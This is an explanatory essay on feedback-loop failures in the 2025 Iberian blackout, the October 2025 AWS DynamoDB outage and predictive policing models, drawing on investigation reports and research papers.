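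Three other facts were harder or impossible to see. The first was the behaviour of rooftop solar panels, which Red Eléctrica could neither observe nor control. When a household's panels trip, the house draws more power from the grid, which the operator sees as rising demand. Demand on the local networks rose by about 317 MW just before the first large trip. Investigators attributed part of this rise to rooftop solar, using data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect the panels to the grid. The cause of the rest remains uncertain because most rooftop systems kept no records that investigators could use.

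Conventional generators were also absorbing less reactive power than Red Eléctrica had requested. Operators elsewhere watch this gap in real time, but EPRI could not establish whether anyone in Spain noticed it that day or telephoned the plants. Spanish operators may not have had the gap on their displays, or they may have overlooked it. The rules allowed a generator to miss its target in a quarter of the five-minute samples each hour, and there was no financial penalty for missing more.

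The protection settings were stored in devices at the plants, and a wrong setting had no visible effect until the voltage reached it. The control room relied on the assumption that plants behaved as the rules required. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that the company's daily calculations always assumed that every generator met its obligations. Boeing had made a similar assumption about pilots, and both safety analyses depended on these assumptions being correct.

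### Why the defences failed

At 12:32, operators had connected about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity. The rest could have absorbed a good deal of reactive power, but a person had to choose a reactor and switch it on. The first large trip came 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise, and the grid was losing synchronism 22 seconds later.

The operators had already made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours, and at one point disconnected 17 reactors in ten minutes. Control rooms usually have software that checks whether the grid could survive another fault, but it often runs only every five to fifteen minutes, so its results may be out of date after a burst of switching. The acid control at Woodland Pulp had a similar problem with old readings.

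Automatic switching would have been faster. France automates about half of such equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Red Eléctrica replied that reactors, which are only on or off, cannot replace generators that adjust continuously. That is true, but it doesn't explain why so much capacity depended on manual switching. The panel recommended automatic control.

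The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers in blocks when the grid's frequency falls. A falling frequency normally means too little generation, and cutting demand restores the balance. On April 28 the frequency fell because so many generators had tripped, and the load shedding worked as designed. But disconnecting customers also removes machines that absorb reactive power and lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage and trip more generators. Bialek includes this effect in the sequence of the collapse, while EPRI says only that load shedding "may have exacerbated" the overvoltage.

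Adding more heavy rotating machines to slow the fall in frequency would not have been enough either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism.

### The operator against the generating companies

Red Eléctrica blamed the power plants. Its own report, from June 2025, concluded that some plants had tripped wrongly and that others had failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to. In March 2026 it claimed in the headline of a press release on the panel's findings that it "did not fail". It counted at least nine incorrect disconnections, whereas the rules require the grid to survive the loss of any one element.

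The generating companies blamed Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that Marina Serrano, the president of their association, Aelec, accused the operator of running the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and of not correcting a weakness that had already caused several alerts. Iberdrola and Endesa, both large generating companies, paid for EPRI's review. Iberdrola also supplied the grid measurements, and Endesa supplied the recordings. EPRI assigns no blame, but most of its criticism concerns how Red Eléctrica planned and ran the grid.

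The strongest evidence in Red Eléctrica's favor comes from simulations by panel members from outside the company. In these, the blackout did not happen if the underperforming generators absorbed more reactive power. The simulations show that the grid lacked absorption but not who should have provided it, so they do not clear the operator. Extra absorption from additional plants in the right places could presumably also have prevented the blackout.

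It is also unclear how many of the plants tripped wrongly. Red Eléctrica pointed out that the transmission voltage was within limits at the time. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a reading of 435.4 kV for one of the trips at 12:33:16, just over the limit, though the trip itself may have affected that measurement. If the voltage on the 220 kV side was too high, a protective device there could have worked correctly even if the trip looked wrong from the 400 kV side. Such a trip would point to poor voltage control inside the shared substation. The panel found both unsuitable protection settings at many plants and badly designed voltage control in some local networks.

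The panel declined to name a single cause and left liability to national authorities. Its diagram of causes includes the underperforming generators and the protection settings, but also the manually operated reactors and the narrow margin above 435 kV. Red Eléctrica's claim that it was cleared therefore goes further than the panel's findings. The panel had some ties to the dispute. The membership list in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) includes one person from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, CNMC, but nobody from a generating company. But experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, and 30 of its 49 members came from regulators.

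The panel reasonably declined to name a single cause, because it found that none of the factors would have caused the collapse alone. The factors were not necessarily equally important, however. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whatever had started it. ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, told reporters that the problem was voltage control rather than renewable energy, and that the remedies did not require advanced technology. In April 2026 CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against the power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

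### Recommendations and new rules

The best count of the panel's recommendations is 21 new and two amended, based on Power Magazine's itemized list. The two amended recommendations originally came from an investigation of a 2024 blackout in southeast Europe. Digital Substation also counts 21, but a news agency report in Swissinfo, *Expertos europeos recomiendan medidas de control de voltaje*, gives 22. All of the recommendations are voluntary.

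Spain had begun changing its rules before the panel finished. Red Eléctrica proposed a new voltage-control procedure in July 2021, but the regulator, CNMC, approved a revised version only in June 2025, after pilot projects and the blackout (CNMC, *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico*, 2026). Solar and wind plants can now volunteer to control voltage by following real-time instructions. By the end of October 2026, plants with a combined capacity of 15,000 MW had qualified, about 46 percent of those eligible (Acosta, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, 2026).

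In September 2025, Red Eléctrica warned CNMC that sudden voltage changes were again threatening the grid. CNMC approved temporary rules that October and renewed them in January 2026, subject to review within a year. Under these rules, some plants must change their output gradually, and more of the day's generation schedule is settled in advance. The government has also approved new reactors and synchronous condensers, which are rotating machines that control voltage without generating power.

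Restarting the grid remains a weak point. CNMC reported in September 2026 that plants had passed tests of starting up without outside power, but that nobody had fully tested the next stage, in which they gradually reconnect customers (Sur in English, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

Other changes were still proposals when CNMC reported in March 2026. Red Eléctrica wanted a formal limit on how fast voltage may change. Under such a limit, the swings on the morning of April 28 would have counted as a defined warning. CNMC recommended that operators consider the voltage and how fast it is changing before they apply the protocol for damping oscillations.

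## The Amazon cloud outage, October 2025

The Iberian grid collapsed less than 90 seconds after its voltage began to rise, too fast for the control room to stop it. Six months later, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had much more time to respond to an outage. Late on October 19, 2025, an automated system erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services in northern Virginia depend on. Engineers found the fault in 50 minutes and repaired it in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted more than 14 hours. They spent much of the remaining time dealing with feedback loops that the fault had set off.

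The main account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, added detail in a talk. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Both accounts come from AWS, whose system failed.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address disappeared. |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified the faulty address record. |
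| 2:25 a.m. | They restored the address. A backlog of server leases began to jam. |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases. |
| 5:28 a.m. | All the leases were back. A backlog of network settings began to move. |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detected health checks failing on working machines. |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off automatic failover. |
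| 1:50 p.m. | New virtual servers were starting normally, with no limits on requests. |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switched automatic failover back on. |

### Records, plans and Enactors

Programs usually refer to a service by name but connect to it through a numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses, using records that list the addresses for each name. If a service's record is empty, new connections fail even when the service's machines are working.

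DynamoDB's traffic in each region goes through hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests across servers. Their capacity changes too often for people to update the DNS records by hand, so AWS used two programs. The Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan for dividing the traffic. The Enactor applied each plan by changing the DNS records.

AWS ran three Enactors, all doing the same job, in separate groups of data centres so that the work could continue if one failed. Before changing a record, an Enactor had to obtain a lock on it, which kept the others out. If the record was already locked, the Enactor waited and tried again.

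### The race

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which independent programs happen to act. Suppose two clerks are selling tickets for a concert with one seat left. Each checks the seating plan, sees that the seat is free and sells it. The seat is sold twice because the second clerk's check is out of date by the time of the sale.

The race at AWS went as follows. The plan numbers are ones that Howard made up for illustration.

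1. Enactor A picked up plan 110 and confirmed that it was newer than the plan in use. It checked this only once, before working through the list of records.
2. A failed to get a lock several times in a row, which was very unusual, and fell far behind. The Planner kept writing new plans.
3. Enactor B applied plan 145 to all the records. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
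4. A finally got its lock and wrote plan 110 over the newer plan in DynamoDB's main record for the region. Its freshness check had been correct at the time but was now stale.
5. B's clean-up deleted plan 110 because it was so old. That plan was now in use, so the deletion removed every address from the record.

The designers had expected that an Enactor might sometimes overwrite a newer plan with a slightly older one, which was harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not anticipated that an Enactor might apply a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

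The next update should have filled the empty record. But each update also had to save a pointer to the previous plan, so that operators could restore it, and the system accepted either both changes or neither. The previous plan was gone, so there was nothing to point to. Every update therefore failed, and operators had to repair the record by hand.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five features that contributed to the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to manage, and the hidden interaction was among these features.

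The race would have been hard to find in advance. Howard pointed out that a test could run a million times without producing the timing that triggers it. After the outage, his team built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer check every state a system can reach. The original design turned out to be free of the race, which small later changes had introduced, so even a perfect check of that design would have missed it.

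### Fifty minutes

Hundreds of alarms went off for Howard's team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers needed about 15 minutes to find it among the others. A DNS lookup for the missing address returned zero results instead of an error message. The plans had long random identifiers, which tired people found hard to tell apart in the middle of the night. Many of the repair tools also depended on a working Enactor.

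Neither account describes anyone rejecting a correct reading. The important alarm was displayed but hard to find. Howard warned that adding another alarm, the usual response to an outage, can make the next outage harder to diagnose. Craig Faust had made a similar complaint about the alarm panel at Three Mile Island.

AWS engineers could see much less during an earlier outage in the same region, on December 7, 2021 (AWS, 2021). A surge of connections overloaded the devices linking two of the company's networks, and repeated attempts to connect kept them overloaded. The congestion also cut off the engineers' live monitoring data, so they worked from logs. They noticed DNS errors and spent much of the first two hours moving DNS traffic away from the congestion. This helped, but the devices did not fully recover until almost seven hours after the surge.

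The 2025 outage lasted about twice as long, although the engineers diagnosed the original fault much faster. The two faults were different, so comparing them is little help in judging the value of monitoring, but the 2025 outage does show that a quick, correct diagnosis does not guarantee a quick recovery.

### Leases that expired in the queue

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers that run on its physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the server every few minutes. A physical server without a lease cannot take on new virtual servers. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so they began failing at 11:48 p.m., and leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual servers already running continued to work normally.

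When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the program started to re-establish leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This feedback loop, set off by DynamoDB's recovery, kept the program busy but stopped it from making progress.

AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. The engineers tried several remedies, working cautiously to avoid causing further damage. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish before they timed out, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

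*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how such a queue can outlast its cause. A server handles three requests per round. If more than four are waiting, the clients behind the excess requests time out and send copies, up to three per round, which join the queue two rounds later. The server cannot distinguish copies from originals, so it handles both. Suppose a single burst of requests arrives in round 1 and no new ones follow.

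| Round | Waiting after a burst of 8 | Waiting after a burst of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 |

After the burst of eight, the copies slow the recovery but do not prevent it. After the burst of ten, the server clears three requests in every round and three copies replace them, so the queue stays at seven forever. Turning away new requests would not help, because none are arriving. Someone has to empty the queue, as the AWS engineers did with their restarts. A queue with room for only nine requests would have prevented the problem by rejecting one request from the burst of ten, and the other nine would have cleared in six rounds.

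### Metastable failures

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of breakdown a metastable failure. A temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the problem has gone. Unlike the Iberian grid, which shut down, the system keeps running and may be extremely busy, but it does very little useful work.

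The theory of metastable failures distinguishes three states. In a stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from any temporary overload by itself. In a vulnerable state, the system can handle its normal load, but a large enough disturbance, the trigger, can start a loop that holds it in the third state, the metastable one. The lease failure fits this theory well. The management program could handle routine renewals but not a whole region's leases at once. The database outage was the trigger, and the timeouts sustained the loop.

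Companies run their systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90 percent of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 requests reach the database each second, ten times what it can handle.

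To recover, operators usually have to shed load by turning away or postponing some of the work. A return to the normal load may not be enough. In an example from Charapko (2024), a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second normally receives 750, but once it has failed, the load must fall below 500 before it recovers. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. They raised the load to 20 for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after the load had returned to 9.5, the queue was still full. When they instead cut the load to 8 after the spike, the server recovered quickly.

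Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common metastable failures are. They identified 21 and added one from inside Twitter. Retries, in which clients repeat unanswered requests, sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers shed load directly in more than 55 percent. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail, so some of these classifications are judgment calls. Companies also mostly publish reports on severe outages. The study is therefore good evidence that metastable failures cause some of the worst outages, but not of how often they happen overall.

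The Twitter case also shows that shedding load sometimes fails. During a test with heavy traffic, requests piled up and filled the memory. The computers then spent more time clearing memory, which slowed the requests and made more of them pile up. Operators cut the load to more than 20 percent below its pre-peak level, but the success rate kept falling until they restarted the service.

Brooker (2021) welcomed the theory but thought it was less new than claimed, because control engineers, health-care researchers and others already knew about similar problems. That criticism seems fair, since a loop of this kind at Three Mile Island kept the pressurizer level high while the crew's own corrections drained the reactor. The theory's main contribution is practical. Engineers who find and repair the trigger expect the system to recover, and the theory gives them a reason to look for a loop if it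 doesn't.

### Health checks that removed working machines

The end of the lease failure caused another problem because hours of delayed network settings now had to reach new virtual servers. By 6:21 a.m., the program that distributes those settings had fallen behind, so new servers started but could not yet communicate properly.

AWS's Network Load Balancer service used some of these servers anyway. The service regularly runs health checks on its servers and removes any that fail from DNS, so that customers' traffic goes elsewhere. That morning, working servers failed the checks because their network settings had not fully arrived. When the servers then passed, the automation put them back, and it removed them again the next time they failed.

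All this switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service across whole groups of data centres. Some customers' applications then had too few machines for their traffic. The failed checks also led to the shutdown of virtual servers needed by Lambda, another AWS service, while replacements were difficult to start.

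A failed health check is only indirect evidence that a machine is broken. It shows that the checker did not get a satisfactory answer, and the software then treats the machine as broken. This is usually correct, but it was wrong while the network settings were late. The engineers recognised the problem and disabled automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the available healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. Until they re-enabled it at 2:09 p.m., they would have had to respond by hand if a group of data centres had really failed. Lexmond (2023) describes another metastable failure in which engineers disabled health checks and forced traffic back to its normal spread.

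It is less clear that the health-check loop at AWS was metastable. The engineers intervened while the network settings were still arriving late, and the delays lasted until 10:36. Nobody can know whether the loop would have continued after that without the intervention.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar loop at a large gaming company. A manager program monitored active servers through regular signals called heartbeats. When some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and missed their heartbeats. The manager put servers that missed heartbeats to sleep and woke replacements, but waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep. In the meantime, the remaining servers had even more work and missed heartbeats too. By the time the replacements woke, they were also overloaded. The number of active servers kept rising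 and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Every part of that system acted to restore normal conditions. The paper's central claim is that metastable failures arise when parts that are stabilizing on their own destabilize one another, and that the order of their actions determines whether the failure persists. In the redesigned manager, a suspect server keeps working until its replacement is ready. The delay before a server is put to sleep must be longer than the time needed to wake one plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. The paper proves that this design works if overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. That condition is a simplification, and the proof applies to a model of the company's system, so the design still needs a test in a real data centre.

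### Finding vulnerable systems in advance

Five months before the outage, researchers including several AWS employees published a way to look for metastable failures before they happen. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple mathematical model of a service's queues and retries, which can show within seconds which settings look dangerous. Engineers then check those settings in a more detailed simulation, then on real machines doing dummy work, and finally on the service itself. Each step is slower and more realistic than the last.

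The main example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In the simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The server was still stuck half an hour later when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35.

If a system processes 10 requests a second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds. By then the client has given up on it and sent others. If every request times out, each one can turn into six attempts, so a normal load of 5 requests a second can become 30. The last request in a queue of 35 waits only 3.5 seconds, so its client gets an answer in time. An engineer might reasonably have chosen the longer queue as safer, because it rejects fewer requests.

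Alvaro and colleagues report that such models let them find and reproduce metastable effects in AWS services within hours instead of weeks. But a model can only reveal interactions among the things it includes, and few engineers would include temperature in a model of network traffic. The 2026 paper describes an incident in which an air-conditioning failure caused a processor to overheat, and a safety program put the machine to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

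The lease failure involved only a queue, a timeout and many servers that all needed attention at once, all of which are elements of these models. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale, but after the outage it said it was building an additional test suite for lease recovery. It also promised to limit incoming work according to queue length, and to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. AWS had switched off the DNS automation worldwide as a precaution, but by October 28 it had fixed the race condition and the automation was running again in every region.

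## Predictive policing and models that shape their own data

The feedback loops in Amazon's data centres caused damage within hours, and customers noticed at once. A loop through a model's training data can take months or years, and nothing visibly breaks. Predictive policing is probably the best-studied example. A police department uses a statistical model of past crime to decide where officers patrol. Officers record the crimes they come across, so a district with more patrols tends to produce more records. The department updates the model with these records, and the model then predicts more crime in the same district.

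The strength of this loop depends on who finds the crime. Researchers call a crime a "discovered incident" if officers find it on patrol and a "reported incident" if a resident tells the police about it. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where patrols go. In a district without patrols, a crime that nobody reports does not enter the data.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They simulated a population that matched the city's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each area used drugs. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland.

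Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in its area. They ran it for every day of 2011 and noted which areas it flagged. If police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

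So far the predictions had inherited bias from the records but had not affected them, so there was no feedback loop. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would increase recorded crime by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. This widened the gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and untargeted areas. Because the 20 percent figure was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime, but not how much more they really find.

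Critics of Lum and Isaac's study objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports rather than arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland records also included reports that had not led to an arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys gave them something to compare with the police data. She added that the feedback loop would make even representative records unrepresentative. She is right about the mechanism, but the type of crime still matters because drug possession rarely has a victim who will call the police. The study also did not use predictions PredPol had made for a real department. The Markup (2021) blamed the shortage of independent reviews on vendors, which had not released their raw data.

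### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a crime record, red for district A and black for district B. Every morning the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends its only patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

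Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, and the patrol finds one crime a day wherever it goes. District A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. On average, A then gets 60 percent of the patrols and so 60 percent of the new records. The new data seem to confirm the old, and the model keeps predicting more crime in A even though the districts have the same amount.

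If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with the most records, the records move steadily further from the truth:

| Day | Records in A and B, patrols in proportion to records (average) | A's share | Records in A and B, every patrol to the top district | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 660 and 440 | 60% | 1,060 and 40 | 96% |

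When there are few records to start with, the results of proportional patrols vary widely around the average. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the districts' starting numbers of records. If A starts with three records and B with one, the probability that A's final share is below *x* is *x*³. A then has a 27 percent chance of ending up with more than 90 percent of the patrols, and only about an 8 percent chance of ending up with between 45 and 55 percent. The amount of crime does not affect these probabilities, as long as it is equal in the two districts.

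When crime rates differ, the urn model sends far too many patrols to the district with more crime. If patrols find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B should get about 52 percent of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. This can take an extremely long time. If both districts start with 100 records, B would need roughly three trillion records before its share reached 90 percent. For districts this similar, the realistic danger is that an old imbalance never goes away.

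The takeover is much faster when the crime rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with 609 and 379 past drug records, letting 1 percent of the records expire each day. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share in the urn model moved towards 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days. They also compared the first district with one that had only seven past records. The first district's correct share was then 61 percent, but the starting records implied 99 percent.

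### How much reported crime helps

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the patrol goes. Let *a* and *b* be the true crime rates in the two districts, and *w* the weight that the model gives to discovered incidents, with 1 − *w* for reported ones. If reports and discoveries both reflect the true rates, the result that Ensign and colleagues derive can be written as an equation for *x*, the share of patrols on which district A settles:

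*x* = *a*(1 − *w* + *wx*) / [*a*(1 − *w* + *wx*) + *b*(1 − *wx*)]

With *w* = 0, the loop disappears and A gets its correct share, *a*/(*a* + *b*). For the two Oakland districts with the most records, equal weights (*w* = 0.5) give about 60 percent instead of the correct 56.7, so the loop causes an error but not a runaway.

For many crimes, police discoveries are a much smaller part of the data. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses report around 80 percent of the crimes that reach the police, while officers on the scene report about 6 percent. With that mix, the equation gives a final share within half a percentage point of the correct one. The loop should therefore be weak for burglary but strong for drug possession.

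Reported crime data have a different problem, because people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using surveys of crime victims in Bogotá, Colombia. Uneven reporting moved predicted hotspots from areas with high crime and low reporting to areas with higher reporting. This error can occur without a feedback loop, and police records alone would not reveal it.

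### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that filters the model's input without changing the model itself. The department discards a larger share of crime records from districts that police visit more often. Suppose that over 100 days a patrol visits A 90 times and B 10 times, and finds a crime on half of its visits to each. That produces 45 records from A and 5 from B. The department keeps 10 percent of A's records and 90 percent of B's, which leaves an average of 4.5 from each, matching the districts' equal crime rates.

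In the example that began with 60 and 40 records, this correction would bring A's average share down to about 57 percent after 100 days and 52 percent after 1,000. It applies only to incidents that patrols discover, since patrols don't produce the reported ones. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm, the predictions fluctuated widely around the correct share.

The correction discards a lot of data. In the 100-day example, the department throws away 41 of its 50 records. The correction also works only if discoveries per visit reflect the true crime rate. If officers search people more aggressively in A than in B, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in A.

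### Why accuracy looks good

The obvious way to check a crime forecast is to compare it with the crimes police later record. When the department sends every patrol to the top district, A, a forecast that the next recorded crime will come from A is always right. If the department chose the district by tossing a coin, the same forecast would be right half the time, so concentrating the patrols in A doubles its measured accuracy.

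Testing the model on held-out records, a standard safeguard in machine learning, does not help because the same patrols produced those records. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a simple explanation of why a method that works for earthquakes can mislead police. Seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens, but police officers are not everywhere, so their records miss some crimes.

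Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, raise a similar concern about medicine. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly, those patients may do badly because they were not treated, and the model will look accurate.

### When retraining settles

Engineers at Google described the general problem before most of this research on policing. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) distinguished two kinds of loop. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as in predictive policing. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world, as when two investment firms' trading models react to the same share prices. The engineers warned that loops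 are harder to detect when they develop gradually, as they may when the models are rarely updated.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles down. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome that it predicts. Their theorem uses these quantities:

- *θ* is the list of numbers that defines a model.
- *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions.
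- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If *θ* changes by one unit, the data shift by at most *ε* units.
- *γ* measures how strongly the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimizes, curves upwards around its lowest point.
- *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. This is the same kind of factor as *g*, which determines whether a disturbance in a feedback loop shrinks or grows. If *ε* is too large, or the loss lacks the required shape, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does.

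A stable model can still be misleading. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to bank lending. Suppose that two groups of borrowers would default 60 and 40 percent of the time at the same interest rate. The bank charges more to the group it considers risky, which makes that group default more often. Each percentage point by which a forecast is above or below 50 moves the group's actual default rate a further 0.3 points in the same direction.

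The bank's first model predicts that 60 percent of the riskier group will default. After the bank raises that group's interest rate, 63 percent default. The next model predicts 63 percent, and 63.9 percent default. The forecasts and the actual default rate both settle at about 64.3 percent. In general, a true difference of *μ* from 50 percent settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*). The final forecasts are exactly right, but the bank's pricing caused about 4.3 percentage points of the default rate.

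This theory does not fit police records perfectly, because it assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, whereas police records accumulate. But it helps explain the urn with equal crime rates, where 60 percent of the patrols produce 60 percent of the new records. The factor is then exactly 1, so nothing moves the allocation back towards the true distribution of crime.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this work to language models retrained on text that language models wrote. Earlier studies had found that models trained this way can gradually lose some of the variety in the original data, a problem known as model collapse.

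### The Los Angeles experiment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the best field evidence on the other side. It analyses arrests from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, had selected the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

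Over 510 test days, the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when analysts did, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to higher crime in the boxes it chose. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent under the analysts.

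This is fairly good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more racially skewed. It does not show that the arrests were fair, since both methods could have shared a bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for one. The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two methods alternated at random, so crimes recorded on the algorithm's days presumably entered the records that the analysts used later, and any slow distortion of those records would have affected both methods.

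The algorithm in the trial also forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims usually report these crimes, so the feedback loop should be weakest for them. Lum and Isaac's result for drug crime and the Los Angeles result can therefore both be right. Brantingham and colleagues thought pessimism might be warranted if a department used arrests or "discretionary crimes" as its data.

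A 2015 study reported the trial's main result, that the algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts and modestly reduced it. Several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The review also describes a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime.

Patrols can also create a balancing loop. If officers deter crime, there is less to record, and the model's prediction for the area should fall. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found that patrols directed by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large urban jurisdiction. Deterrence makes the model's accuracy even harder to test, because a correct forecast can look wrong if the patrol prevents the crime.

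### Baltimore and current use

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to areas with a lot of recent crime. It simulates 300 days under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

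Both methods produced feedback loops, so the problem did not begin with machine learning. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, and usually treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally. But its patrols became more unequally distributed among neighbourhoods in all eight, which suggests its advantage might not last. The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. The algorithm's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults alone, and mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes.

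The simulation left out deterrence, treated Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes and assumed that every neighbourhood reported crime at the same rate. It is therefore weak evidence about which neighbourhoods Baltimore actually over-polices, but better evidence that a department cannot work out the direction of the bias from general principles.

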